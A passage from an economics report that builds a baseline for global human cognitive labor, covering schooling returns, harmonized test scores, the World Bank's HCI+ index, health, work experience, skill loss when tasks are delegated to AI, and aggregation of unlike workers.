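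Gethin tested the same objection on whole regions, using school programs in India and Indonesia and compulsory schooling laws in the United States. One more year of average schooling raised a region's income by 8 to 15 percent, about as much as studies of the same programs found for individuals. If diplomas only sorted people, individuals' gains should have come largely at their neighbors' expense, and regional income should have risen much less. The test is strong but not conclusive, because better-credentialed workers in one region could still win jobs and business from other regions.

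Society's return to schooling can also differ from the private one. Breton (2016) estimated that an extra year of schooling among people aged 20 to 24 raised GDP by 3 percent in the first five years but by 6 to 7 percent after 45 years, as they gained experience. The later figure is what the production function predicts without spillovers, because a 10 percent rise in h raises output by about 6 percent when the labor share is 60 percent and capital is held fixed. Some economists find larger spillovers from educated workers to their colleagues and cities, but a forecaster measuring the supply of cognitive labor can leave these out because they affect A in the production function, not h.

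These returns also imply that the world's labor supply has improved greatly. The published version of *Distributional Growth Accounting* (Gethin 2025) attributes to education about 45 percent of global economic growth from 1980 to 2019, and about 60 percent of income growth among the poorest fifth of people. The working paper, which gave slightly higher shares, explains the method. Gethin lowered schooling in present-day surveys to its 1980 level, cut incomes by the corresponding returns, and adjusted for the higher pay scarcer graduates would earn.

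World income per person roughly doubled over the period, so education's 45 percent share of growth means that income in 2019 would have been about 22 percent lower without the extra schooling, rather than 45 percent lower. In 33 countries with older surveys, Gethin found that new technology favoring educated workers accounted for 20 to 30 percent of the benefit from schooling. A forecaster who uses today's returns to schooling for 2040 is therefore assuming that AI will not change them.

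### Putting test scores on one scale

Years of schooling are a poor measure of what pupils learned. *Measuring human capital using global learning data* (Angrist, Djankov and colleagues, 2021) cites figures showing that three-quarters of grade 3 pupils in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could not read a sentence such as "the name of the dog is Puppy". Rich countries compare their pupils with international tests such as PISA and TIMSS, but most poor countries use regional tests or none.

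Angrist and colleagues combined seven testing programs into one database, Harmonized Learning Outcomes, covering 164 countries and 98 percent of the world's population from 2000 to 2017. They used results from countries that take both a regional and an international test to convert scores between the two scales. For example, these countries might average 500 on the regional test, with a standard deviation of 100, and 380 on the international test, with a standard deviation of 90. A country that scores 550 on the regional test is half a standard deviation above that average, so its converted score is 380 + 0.5 × 90 = 425.

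The conversion works only if both tests cover the same kinds of pupils and similar skills, and if the countries that link them are typical. Angrist and colleagues therefore matched tests by subject and school level, and within adjacent years. When they compared their primary reading scores with a smaller database that links tests through shared questions, the correlation was 0.98. The regional averages are far apart:

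- North America, 529
- Europe and Central Asia, 489
- East Asia and the Pacific, 445
- Latin America and the Caribbean, 402
- Middle East and North Africa, 399
- Sub-Saharan Africa, 342
- South Asia, 335

The World Bank uses these scores to scale down years of schooling:

learning-adjusted years = years of schooling × score / 625

Learning-adjusted years of school are expected years multiplied by a country's test score as a share of 625, the TIMSS benchmark for advanced performance. Children in Ghana can expect 11.6 years of school and children in Brazil 11.7, but their primary scores of 229 and 426 reduce those to 4.3 and 8.0 learning-adjusted years.

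A's 13 years of schooling at a test score of 520 become 10.8 learning-adjusted years, and B's 7 years at 380 become 4.3. The World Bank's *Human Capital Index Plus (HCI+)* assigns a 12 percent return to each learning-adjusted year, so the 6.56-year gap makes A's worker exp(0.12 × 6.56) = 2.20 times as productive as B's. B's 52,500 cognitive hours are therefore equivalent to 23,900 of A's.

Most of the increase from 1.82 to 2.20 comes from the higher return rather than the scores, since learning-adjusted years at 10 percent give a ratio of 1.93. A higher return is reasonable because a year of full learning should be worth more than an average year in class. In A, 12 percent per adjusted year equals 0.12 × 520 / 625, or 10 percent per ordinary year. But the Bank's analysis supports anything from 9 to 12 percent, and at 9 percent the ratio falls to 1.80, almost the same as the 1.82 for raw years.

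The adjustment also conflicts with wage data from within poor countries. In B, a 12 percent return per learning-adjusted year equals only 7.3 percent per ordinary year, but Mincer returns are usually higher in low-income countries than in rich ones. A high return in a poor country partly reflects how few educated people there are, so it does not measure how much the country's schools teach.

Todd Schoellman avoided this problem in *Education Quality and Development Accounting* (2012) by comparing people in one labor market. The paper measures how much each additional year of schooling raised the American wages of immigrants who had finished their schooling abroad. Immigrants from rich countries gained more per year than immigrants from poor ones. Selection matters less here than in a comparison of wage levels, because if a country sends unusually able migrants at every level of schooling,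 their wages are all higher but the gain per year is the same. Poor English or employers' distrust of foreign diplomas could still reduce the gain. Schoellman concluded that differences in school quality matter about as much as differences in years of schooling, and the World Bank cites this work among its reasons for choosing 12 percent.

The next table applies both methods to actual countries, using UNDP's mean years for 2023 and Angrist and colleagues' average scores for 2000 to 2017. An hour of work in the United States is set to 1.

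| Country | Mean years | Score | Learning-adjusted years | Hour at 10% per raw year | Hour at 12% per adjusted year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13.9 | 521 | 11.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Japan | 12.7 | 553 | 11.2 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Chile | 11.3 | 449 | 8.1 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Mexico | 9.3 | 435 | 6.5 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Kenya | 8.6 | 444 | 6.1 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| India | 6.9 | 368 | 4.1 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
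| Uganda | 6.3 | 369 | 3.7 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

For India, the correction removes almost a fifth of the effective labor supply. However, it applies recent pupils' test scores to adults' years of schooling, and anyone older than about 38 in 2026 was past the usual age for grade 6 before the database begins. Using recent scores for older workers may be acceptable where learning has changed little, as in the Middle East and North Africa, where scores stayed around 380 from 2000 to 2015 while primary enrollment rose from 95 to 99 percent. It is less accurate for a country that recently transformed its schools.

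Angrist and colleagues use a different formula in their own analysis, adding test scores to years instead of multiplying them:

h = exp(rS + wL)

L is the test score in standard deviations. The formula uses 10 percent for r and 20 percent per standard deviation for w, which comes from US data. If 100 points make one standard deviation, as on the original PISA and TIMSS scales, A's 140-point lead adds 0.28 to the exponent and the ratio becomes exp(0.60 + 0.28) = 2.41. Under this formula, better schools bring the same percentage gain to someone with two years of schooling as to someone with sixteen. Multiplying years of schooling by school quality makes more sense when many workers barely attended.

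### Test scores and national income

Human capital explains much more of the income gap between countries when school quality is counted along with years of schooling. Angrist and colleagues compared countries near the top and bottom of the world distribution of output per worker. Years of schooling alone accounted for 27 percent of the logarithmic gap, and adding test scores raised that to 44 percent. Another common way to decompose the differences gives 7 and 18 percent. Earlier estimates of human capital's share ranged from almost nothing to nearly everything, partly because the studies made different assumptions about how easily educated and uneducated workers can replace each other.

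Test scores also predict growth somewhat better than years of schooling do. Across 107 countries, Angrist and colleagues found that a one percent difference in learning was associated with two to four times as much extra growth from 2000 to 2010 as a one percent difference in other human capital measures. That ratio overstates the advantage, because scores vary much less between countries than years of schooling do, which makes a one percent difference in scores relatively larger. Together with initial income, learning accounted for 30 percent of the variation in growth, compared with 26 percent for the Penn World Table's human capital index. Some of the tests were also taken after the growth they are used to explain.

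Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann had found a stronger relationship in *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?* (2012). Among 50 countries, test scores one standard deviation higher were associated with annual growth about two percentage points faster from 1960 to 2000, and years of schooling explained little more of the difference in growth once scores were included. Two extra points of growth a year for 40 years would make income 2.2 times what it would otherwise be. In the wage data behind Angrist and colleagues' formula, a worker with scores one standard deviation higher earns only about 22 percent more.

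Skilled populations may adopt new technology faster, which would raise everyone's output without showing up in wage differences between individuals. Countries with good schools also tend to have other advantages, such as competent governments, whose effects a comparison of 50 countries cannot fully separate from the effects of schooling. The wage figure is safer for a human baseline because the baseline measures how much work people do now, not how fast their economy will grow.

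### Testing adults

Testing adults avoids inferring their skills from those of today's pupils. In the 2023 round of its Survey of Adult Skills, the OECD tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies on literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving (reaching a goal when information or conditions change). On average across participating OECD countries, 18 percent of adults scored below basic proficiency in all three. Over the previous decade, average literacy improved significantly only in Finland and Denmark, even though younger, better-schooled people were replacing older workers almost everywhere.

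Employers pay for the skills such tests measure. Using the survey's previous round, Hanushek and colleagues found in *Returns to Skills around the World* (2015) that a one standard deviation advantage in numeracy was associated with about 18 percent higher wages among workers aged 35 to 54. This is close to the 20 percent that Angrist and colleagues use for school tests, even though the two methods rely on different people and exams.

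Adult tests cover few poor countries. Nearly all participants in the 2023 survey are rich or upper-middle-income economies, so it provides little data on the 1.7 billion workers in the lower two income groups. In *Skills-Adjusted Human Capital Shows Rising Global Gap* (2021), Wolfgang Lutz and colleagues scaled the mean years of schooling of working-age adults in 185 countries by literacy skills, which they predicted where no suitable test existed. The gap between the most and least skilled populations grew over time. The results for the poorest countries depend heavily on the predictions.

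Some household surveys in poor countries include a short reading test, in which people read a sentence aloud. Kaffenberger and Pritchett (2020) combined literacy and schooling data from these surveys to estimate the effect of education separately from the effect of time in school. The test can identify people who learned almost nothing, but it cannot distinguish a competent bookkeeper from a brilliant one.

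School test data are also sparse in places with large populations. Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa supply only 21 percent of the observations in the Harmonized Learning Outcomes database. Bangladesh, Nigeria and Pakistan, home to around 650 million people, are in it only because the researchers included an early-grade reading assessment. Pupils take the tests at school, so the scores leave out children who never enrolled or had already dropped out. Angrist and colleagues treat the scores as an upper bound for that reason.

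Even a perfect test of reading, mathematics and science would miss much of what makes cognitive work valuable, such as a lawyer's knowledge of contract law, a nurse's judgment about which patient to see first, or a manager's ability to settle a dispute. People learn these skills largely through specialized training and work. Countries with low scores may lack them too, but nobody has tested that worldwide. The problem is worse for comparisons with AI, because language models do very well on written exams, so comparing them with people on exam scores would favor the models.

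### The schooling of cognitive workers

The ratios so far describe the average worker. People with more schooling hold most of the cognitive jobs, so a national average understates the quality of cognitive labor. The error is larger in poor countries, where those jobs go to a small, unusually well-educated group.

Keep the earlier 80/20 split of cognitive time, which put two-thirds of A's workers and about 8 percent of B's in cognitive jobs. Suppose those workers have 14 years of schooling in A and 13 in B, and everyone else has 11 and about 6.5. The national averages are still 13 and 7. At 10 percent a year, the average hour of cognitive work has these values:

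| Measure | A | B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| h at the national average | 3.67 | 2.01 | 1.82 |
| h weighted by cognitive hours | 3.94 | 2.38 | 1.66 |
| h of workers in cognitive jobs only | 4.06 | 3.67 | 1.11 |

Using the national average understates B's cognitive labor by about 15 percent under the task method, which includes thinking done in manual jobs, and by 45 percent under the occupation method, which includes only cognitive jobs. The occupation method gives B far fewer cognitive hours than the task method does, but each hour is almost as good as an hour in A.

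Equal years at university do not mean equal skills, however. Paolo Martellini, Todd Schoellman and Jason Sockin measured the difference in *The Global Distribution of College Graduate Quality* (2024), using the earnings of graduates of 2,800 colleges in 48 countries. They used data on migrants to compare graduates of different countries' colleges who worked in the same labor market. They found that graduates of colleges in the richest countries have about 50 percent more human capital than those from colleges in the poorest.

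Learning-adjusted years give nearly the same answer. If graduates in A and B each have 16 years of schooling, scores of 520 and 380 put them 3.6 adjusted years apart. At 12 percent a year, A's graduate is then 1.54 times as productive. The agreement is partly luck, since A and B are invented, but it suggests that a forecaster should count an hour of graduate-level work in a poor country as roughly two-thirds of an hour in a rich one. That is well above the 0.45 that learning-adjusted years give for B's average worker.

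## Health, work experience and the World Bank's 2026 index

Schooling measures leave out illness and work experience, which also affect what a worker can do in an hour. Economists usually estimate the contribution of health to human capital from adult height, and that of experience from how pay rises over a career. The World Bank's HCI+ combines schooling, health and experience in a single score.

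### Height as a stand-in for health

Most countries have rough figures for how many adults die young and how many children are too short for their age, but these don't convert directly into productivity. Height helps link health to productivity because hunger and repeated infections in childhood leave people shorter, and shorter people earn less. Weil (2007), in *Accounting for the Effect of Health on Economic Growth*, combined estimates of how health affects individuals with data on height, adult survival and the age at which girls first menstruate, which tends to be later in poorly nourished populations.

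The economist Aart Kraay used the same approach for the World Bank's first Human Capital Index. The World Bank's *Reproducibility Package for the Human Capital Index Plus* sets out the arithmetic:

- Each centimeter of adult height is worth about 3.4 percent of earnings.
- Stunted children, whose height is more than two standard deviations below the reference for their age, grow up about 10.2 centimeters shorter. The earnings penalty is 10.2 × 0.034 = 0.347 in logarithms, so a worker who was not stunted earns exp(0.347) = 1.41 times as much as one who was.
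- The difference between a country where no 15-year-old lives to 60 and one where all do corresponds to 19.2 centimeters, or 0.653 in logarithms. No country is near the first extreme. A ten-point rise in adult survival corresponds to 1.9 centimeters and about 6.5 percent of earnings.

The Bank gives each measure half weight because both reflect the same underlying health. If 30 percent of a country's children are stunted, its score falls by 0.5 × 0.347 × 0.30 = 0.052, or about 5 percent of earnings.

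By this method, health explains a modest part of the income gap between countries. Weil estimated that removing all health differences would reduce the variance of the logarithm of GDP per worker by 9.9 percent. The ratio of GDP per worker between countries at the 90th and 10th percentiles would fall from 20.5 to 17.9. Weil's preliminary 2001 draft put health's share of the variance at 17 percent, so the estimate is sensitive to data and method.

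Other studies also link early health to later pay, without using height. *What doesn't kill you makes you poorer* found that Indian men born in districts and years with lower infant mortality earned higher wages in 2005. In Norway, a 10 percent increase in birthweight raised adult earnings by 1 percent, according to research cited by Holla, Schady and Silva (2026) in *Building Human Capital Where It Matters*, the World Bank book published alongside HCI+.

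### What height misses about thinking

Anne Case and Christina Paxson found in *Stature and Status* (2008) that taller children in Britain and the United States did better on cognitive tests, and that the test scores explained much of the extra pay tall adults receive. Good nutrition before birth and in infancy helps both the brain and the bones develop.

That finding creates a problem for HCI+, though. If tall people earn more partly because they learned more at school, the index counts some of that benefit twice, once through the test scores in its education part and again in its health part. The height premium may also partly reflect physical strength, which matters more to a porter than to a bookkeeper.

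Average height can mislead between countries too. Angus Deaton showed in *Height, Health, and Development* (2007) that Africans are taller than their incomes and childhood disease rates would predict. A forecaster who judged mental capacity from height alone would rank some very poor countries above much richer ones. HCI+ avoids the worst of this problem by using survival and stunting rates instead of height itself, but it still bases their weights on height.

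Iodine deficiency can do great damage with little visible sign. The fetal brain needs thyroid hormone, which the body makes from iodine, but a mild shortage may not stunt the child's growth. *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency* (2017), by James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and Weil, compares Second World War recruits born before and after iodized salt arrived in the United States in 1924, in places with more or less natural iodine. The army sent higher scorers to its air forces, so the paper uses assignment there as a sign of higher scores. Iodized salt raised IQ by about 15 points, or one standard deviation, in the most deficient quarter of the population. At the 20 percent wage return per standard deviation that Angrist and colleagues use for test scores, that gain is worth about 22 percent more output per hour.

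Lead does less damage per person but affects far more people. In *The Effect of Lead Exposure on Children's Learning in the Developing World* (2023), Lee Crawfurd and colleagues pooled earlier studies, corrected for publication bias, and found that each unit increase in the natural logarithm of blood lead lowered learning by 0.12 standard deviations. If children average 1 microgram per deciliter in one country and 5 in another, the difference in learning is 0.12 × ln 5 = 0.19 standard deviations, or about 4 percent of earnings. Crawfurd and colleagues attribute over a fifth of the learning gap between rich and poor countries to lead.

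For children, test scores already include this loss, so a forecaster who uses them should not subtract it again. But recent pupils' scores do not capture the loss among today's workers, many of whom grew up with leaded gasoline. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, about 2.6 each.

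Ageing affects mental capacity even after adult height is fixed. Most studies compare people of different ages at one time, which mixes the effects of ageing with those of schooling in different decades. Eric Hanushek and colleagues avoided this in *Age and Cognitive Skills* (2025) by using tests that the same German adults took about three and a half years apart. Average literacy and numeracy rose into people's forties, then literacy declined slightly and numeracy declined more. Workers who used these skills more than average at work and at home showed no decline up to 65, the oldest age studied. The findings cover one rich country, but they suggest that an older workforce in cognitive jobs loses less skill than a simple age adjustment would imply.

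### Healthy, educated working years

Lim, Updike and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring human capital*, a study in *The Lancet*, measured health more directly. They used seven conditions linked to learning or productivity: stunting, wasting, anaemia, cognitive impairment, vision loss, hearing loss and infectious disease. Their measure covers 195 countries from 1990 to 2016:

expected human capital = healthy years lived between ages 20 and 64 × (learning-adjusted years of education ÷ 18)

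A person can live at most 45 years in that age range. If people in a country live 40 of them on average, have a health score of 0.85 out of 1, and complete 9 learning-adjusted years of education, the result is 40 × 0.85 × 9/18 = 17 years.

Finland came first in 2016 with 28.4 years and Niger last with less than 1.6. The United States ranked 27th, China 44th and India 158th. Median growth in GDP per person was 2.60 percent a year in the quarter of countries that improved most from 1990 to 2016 and 1.45 percent in the quarter that improved least. Causation could run in either direction.

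The 18-to-1 ratio between Finland and Niger does not indicate relative output per worker. The formula multiplies by schooling, so it counts somebody who never went to school as zero, although such people farm, trade and raise families. The Mincer approach counts them as one reference unit. Cutting learning-adjusted schooling from four years to one lowers Lim and colleagues' measure by 75 percent, but it lowers h by only 30 percent at a 12 percent return to schooling.

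Lim and colleagues' health score also has weaknesses for this purpose. They set the weights by principal components analysis, which finds the pattern by which the seven conditions vary together, so the weights do not measure how much each condition reduces output. The score includes cognitive impairment only as moderate or worse developmental delay, so it misses a loss of three or four IQ points spread across a whole population.

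### Learning at work

Workers also build human capital on the job. Holla and colleagues estimate that pay rises by a worldwide average of about 2.5 percent with each year of experience and levels off at around age 50. Economists rarely know how many years someone has actually worked, so they use potential experience, the X in the Mincer equation.

David Lagakos and colleagues found in *Life Cycle Wage Growth across Countries* (2018) that pay rises about twice as steeply with experience in rich countries as in poor ones. The World Bank's newer survey data show a similar pattern. Holla and colleagues estimate that a Brazilian man acquires about half as much human capital through work as an American man, and an Indian man about half as much as a Brazilian.

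The kind of job explains much of this. Around 70 percent of workers in low- and middle-income countries work in small-scale farming, low-quality self-employment or firms with fewer than five workers, compared with 20 percent in high-income countries. In low- and middle-income countries, a year of self-employment adds 1.4 percent to earnings, compared with 2.5 percent for a year of wage work. Among smallholders in six African countries, productivity barely rises with years of farming.

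Abler people may simply choose wage jobs, which would make those jobs look like better teachers than they are. To deal with this, Holla and colleagues followed the same people over time:

| Country | Comparison | Better-learning job | Other job |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yearly gain over first five years | 6.5% in wage work | 3.8% in self-employment |
| China | Yearly gain over first five years | 5.5% in wage work | 2.2% in self-employment |
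| Brazil | Yearly gain, workers who moved to a large firm against those who stayed in a small one | 3.3% after the move | 1.8% |

The Brazilian movers also received an immediate 10.5 percent raise, which can't reflect learning because it came on arrival. The study is strong evidence that some jobs offer faster wage growth, but it doesn't settle how much of that growth comes from skill. Pay also rises with age because workers find jobs that suit them better. Experience raises pay faster for people with more schooling, and Holla and colleagues cite Lagakos's estimate that this difference accounts for 25 to 40 percent of the gap between rich and poor countries' profiles.

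HCI+ uses returns to work experience of 3.0 percent a year for adults in wage jobs and 1.8 percent for adults in other work. For people aged 18 to 24, the rates are 3.9 and 2.0 percent. If all of country A's workers hold wage jobs, all of B's do other work, and both groups average 20 years of experience, the difference in returns raises the value of A's hour relative to B's by a factor of exp(20 × 0.012) = 1.27. Combined with the factor of 1.82 from raw schooling, this makes one of A's hours worth 2.32 of B's, so B's 52,500 cognitive hours equal about 22,700 of A's.

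That overstates the difference for cognitive labor, because B's clerks, teachers and nurses are more likely than its farmers to have employers. If half of B's cognitive work is wage work, the experience factor drops to 1.13 and B has about 25,600 hours.

The World Bank gives different figures for how much human capital comes from work. Its *Learning and Work* page says people learn at least 25 percent of their career skills on the job, while its summary of the 2026 index says roughly half of human capital is acquired at work. In HCI+, the work component can contribute at most 87 of 325 points, or 27 percent.

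### Forgetting, and the effect of AI

HCI+ assumes that skills fade when people don't use them, so each year out of work lowers log earnings by 0.0125, about 1.25 percent. The Bank cites Michael Dinerstein, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Constantine Yannelis (2022) for this rate. They studied Greek teachers waiting for a post and found that each extra year without a classroom lowered test scores among the teachers' later pupils by 0.05 standard deviations. The study's headline estimate of skill loss was 4.3 percent a year, so the Bank's rate may understate the effect of long spells out of work. Teaching may also be unusual, and nobody has measured forgetting across many occupations and countries.

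AI raises the related question of whether workers lose skills when they hand tasks to a machine and stop practicing them. The evidence so far is mixed.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents in *Generative AI at Work* (2025) and found that the agents learned from AI. An assistant that suggested replies raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average, and novices gained the most. When the assistant was down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it. The assistant was trained on the best agents' conversations, and its users had apparently picked up those agents' habits.

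Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found the opposite in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50 percent on a later quiz taken without AI, compared with 67 percent for the other group, and was not significantly faster at the work. Within the AI group, developers who asked the assistant to explain concepts did well on the quiz and those who had it write the code did worst, but these subgroups were too small for the comparison to be strong evidence.

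Experienced workers may lose skills after they start using AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centers before and after they introduced AI that highlights possible growths. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths fell from 28.4 percent before the change to 22.4 percent afterward. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

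These results are compatible if workers learn from AI when they study its answers and lose skills when they only pass them on. All three studies tested tools that helped with a step of the work, whereas agents that complete whole tasks leave the worker less to practice.

The HCI+ rates give a rough idea of how much delegating tasks to AI could reduce a worker's unaided skill. Suppose a worker in a wage job delegates a third of her tasks to AI, and her skill at those tasks fades as if she were out of work. Her unaided skill grows by (2/3) × 3.0 − (1/3) × 1.25 = 1.6 percent a year instead of 3.0 percent. After ten years she is 13 percent less productive without AI than she would have been, or 22 percent less at Dinerstein's rate of forgetting. This is a pessimistic case because it assumes she learns nothing from supervising AI.

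A forecaster would not see this in the worker's pay as long as the AI keeps working. It matters for the human baseline because human labor "without AI" gradually becomes different from human labor before AI.

### Calculating a country's HCI+ score

The Bank adds three component scores, for health, education and work, on a logarithmic scale multiplied by 100. Take a third invented country, C, with these conditions:

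- 85 percent of 15-year-olds would survive to age 60 at current death rates, and 70 percent of young children are not stunted.
- Children can expect 1 year of pre-primary education and 10 years of school, the average test score is 400, and 15 percent complete a degree.
- Among people aged 18 to 24, 50 percent are in the labor force and 15 percent of those are unemployed.
- Among people aged 25 to 64, 70 percent are in the labor force and 5 percent of those are unemployed.
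- Half of working people in both age groups have wage jobs.

**Health.** The score is 0.5 × (0.6528 × 0.85 + 0.3468 × 0.70) = 0.399, or 39.9 points out of 50.

For education, C's eleven years of schooling at a test score of 400 equal 11 × 400/625 = 7.04 learning-adjusted years, which contribute 0.845 at 12 percent each. A four-year degree adds 16 percent a year, or 0.64, and 15 percent of C's population are graduates, so they contribute 0.64 × 0.15 = 0.096. The sum is 0.941, or 94.1 points out of a possible 188. The Bank gives no credit for graduates beyond half the population, so a country where 70 percent finish university scores no higher on this item than one where 50 percent do.

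Between ages 18 and 24, the share in work is 0.50 × 0.85 = 0.425. Another 0.15 complete degrees, which leaves 0.425 who neither work nor study. Half of workers have wage jobs, so the average return is (3.9 + 2.0)/2 = 2.95 percent. Over seven years that gives 7 × (0.0295 × 0.425 − 0.0125 × 0.425) = 0.051, or 5.1 points.

For ages 25 to 64, the share in work is 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665 and the average return is 2.4 percent. The Bank multiplies by half the expected number of years lived between 25 and 64, because an adult picked at random is on average halfway through. It estimates this half as 0.5 × exp(0.5 × 0.85 + 3.18) = 18.4 years. The work component is therefore 18.4 × (0.024 × 0.665 − 0.0125 × 0.335) = 0.217, or 21.7 points.

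C's score is 39.9 + 94.1 + 5.1 + 21.7 = 160.8, or about 161 out of 325. Anyone checking this against the Bank's summary will find that its scoring table misprints the figure for adults in non-wage work as 7 years instead of 20.

The Bank divides exp(1.61) by exp(3.25), the value for a country with full marks, to put the score on the 0-to-1 scale of the original Human Capital Index. The result, 0.19, is not comparable with the scores the Bank published in 2018 and 2020, because the earlier formula had no work or university component and used an 8 percent return to schooling. That formula would give C about 0.52, before a small deduction for deaths under age five.

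Under the formula, C would gain 21 points if its test scores rose from 400 to 500, 5 if stunting ended, and 22 if every adult worked, with the same mix of jobs. Using Dinerstein's 4.3 percent for forgetting would lower C's score by 28 points, more than any one of these changes would add.

### The 2026 scores

The world average is 186. In the World Bank's results, the high-income countries' lead over low-income ones comes mostly from education:

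| Country group | Health | Education | Work | HCI+ | Productivity relative to high-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 46 | 152 | 54 | 252 | 1.00 |
| Upper-middle-income | 45 | 119 | 40 | 205 | 0.63 |
| Lower-middle-income | 39 | 88 | 26 | 153 | 0.37 |
| Low-income | 36 | 52 | 25 | 115 | 0.25 |

The components of some groups don't add up exactly to the published totals. The last column exponentiates the gap in points, as the Bank recommends for large differences. High-income countries lead low-income ones by 137 points, and exp(1.37) = 3.9, so a child born in a high-income country can expect to be about 3.9 times as productive as one born in a low-income country. Treating 137 points as 137 percent would give a factor of only 2.4. Taken separately, the education gap accounts for a factor of 2.7, work for 1.3 and health for 1.1.

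Japan has the highest score, 284, and Afghanistan the lowest, 80. São Tomé and Príncipe's work score is −10, because so many adults there are out of work that the formula subtracts more for forgetting than it adds for learning. Countries with similar incomes can score very differently. Viet Nam scores 214, 82 points more than South Africa. Worldwide, women score about 20 points lower than men because fewer of them have jobs, even though they do better in health and education.

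The Bank calculates that children could earn 47 percent more than expected if their countries matched strong performers at a similar income. That is a loss of 1 − 1/1.47, or 32 percent, of potential earnings, so the Bank's headline that children will "forgo 47 percent of their future potential earnings" overstates the loss.

According to the World Bank (2026), 86 of 129 low- and middle-income countries saw a decline in nutrition, learning or workforce skills between 2010 and 2025. A country counts if any one of the three declined, so human capital as a whole did not necessarily fall in two-thirds of them. Some of the declines were large. Holla and colleagues report that average test scores fell by 32 points in low-income countries and 28 in lower-middle-income ones. Africans born in 1996 are on average 3 centimeters shorter than those born in 1966.

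### HCI+ as a human baseline

HCI+ covers most of the influences on quality per hour and expresses them in units of earnings. Its main drawback is that it describes future workers, not present ones, so multiplying it by the current number of workers could misstate today's labor supply. *HCI Plus Methodology* (Decerf, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to life expectancy at birth, which applies today's death rates to a newborn's whole life.

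Nearly everyone who will be working in 2030 has already spent years in school. In Indonesia, the stunting rate fell from 37 percent to under 20 percent between 2018 and 2024. This raises the country's index score at once, but the children won't join the labor force until the 2040s. Where learning has declined, the index instead understates the skills of today's workers. A 32-point fall in test scores lowers the score of a country with ten years of schooling by about 6 index points, although it doesn't change what adults already know.

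Besides double-counting employment, the work component understates the productivity of each hour worked, because the index averages workers with people who are losing skills outside work. If C's workers had been employed continuously since 18, their work score would be 65 points instead of 27, and their productivity would be exp(0.38) = 1.46 times what C's overall score implies. The correction is smaller in countries where most adults have jobs, so the raw index exaggerates the gap in quality per hour between those countries and C.

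The Bank also treats the components as largely independent, though it acknowledges that they are not. Stunted children tend to leave school earlier and learn less while they are there. Multiplying average years by average scores understates learning if the children who stay longest also learn most. More importantly, the index understates total output when advantages cluster in the same people, because averages hide inequality here as they do for years of schooling. If half a population would score 110 and the other half 210, the average score of 160 converts to 4.95 units of productivity per person, but the true average is (3.00 + 8.17)/2 = 5.59, or 13 percent more.

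Weighting each income group by its productivity in the table, with 0.35 for the lower two groups combined, reduces the earlier middle estimate of 1.16 billion cognitive worker-years to roughly 0.76 billion high-income equivalents. Using the index this way would make an AI workforce look about 50% larger relative to human labor than the unweighted estimate does. The weighted total is probably too low, because people in cognitive jobs are better educated than others in their countries and because of the two errors just described.

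*Development accounting using PIAAC data*, a set of slides by Hidalgo Cabrillana, notes that few measures cover the adults who are working now and proposes using the OECD's adult skills tests instead. A test taken at 45 includes the effects of childhood lead exposure, later illness, practice and forgetting, so a forecaster doesn't need to estimate each one separately. For the rich countries that take part, these tests are a better basis for estimating cognitive quality per hour than HCI+. For other countries, a forecaster who uses HCI+ should at least remove the work component and estimate experience from data on the workers themselves.

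## Adding unlike workers together

To get a country's total from individual quality scores, most economists add up efficiency units, which is how B's 52,500 cognitive hours became equivalent to 28,800 of A's. This assumes that workers can replace one another at the rate their scores imply, however many of each there are. Under that assumption, if one doctor equals five porters, a hospital could replace every doctor with five porters and treat as many patients as before.

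Economists call two kinds of workers perfect substitutes if employers can always swap one for the other at a fixed rate. If skilled and unskilled workers were perfect substitutes, training more skilled workers would never change the ratio between their wages. In practice, the wage ratio changes with supply. The elasticity of substitution between the two groups is the percentage by which employers raise their ratio of skilled to unskilled workers when the relative wage of skilled workers falls by one percent. Perfect substitutes have an infinite elasticity.

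Benjamin Jones (not the Jones who wrote *A.I. and Our Economic Future*) reports in *The Human Capital Stock* (2014) that most estimates of the elasticity lie between 1 and 2. Antonio Ciccone and Giovanni Peri (2005) estimated it at about 1.5, using US compulsory schooling laws that changed the supply of educated workers for reasons unrelated to employers' demand. Jones warns that most of this evidence comes from rich countries and may not hold for the much larger differences between rich and poor countries.

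### The constant-elasticity formula

The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula replaces the simple sum:

H = [(e_u L_u)^((ε−1)/ε) + (e_s L_s)^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

H is the country's total labor input. L_u and L_s are the numbers of unskilled and skilled workers, e_u and e_s are the efficiency units each kind supplies, and ε is the elasticity. As ε grows very large, the exponents approach 1 and the formula becomes the sum of efficiency units.

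In a competitive market, each wage equals the extra output from one more worker. Differentiating H with respect to L_s gives H^(1/ε) × e_s^((ε−1)/ε) × L_s^(−1/ε), and the expression for unskilled workers is the same with u in place of s. Dividing the first by the second cancels H, along with capital and TFP, which raise both wages equally. What remains is the skill premium, the ratio of the skilled wage to the unskilled wage:

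w_s / w_u = (e_s / e_u)^((ε−1)/ε) × (L_s / L_u)^(−1/ε)

The premium rises when skilled workers are more efficient and falls when they are more plentiful. At an elasticity of 1.5, doubling the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers cuts the premium by 37 percent if nothing else changes.

Nobody observes efficiency directly, but surveys record wages and numbers of workers. Rearranging the equation gives the efficiency that would explain them:

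e_s / e_u = (w_s / w_u)^(ε/(ε−1)) × (L_s / L_u)^(1/(ε−1))

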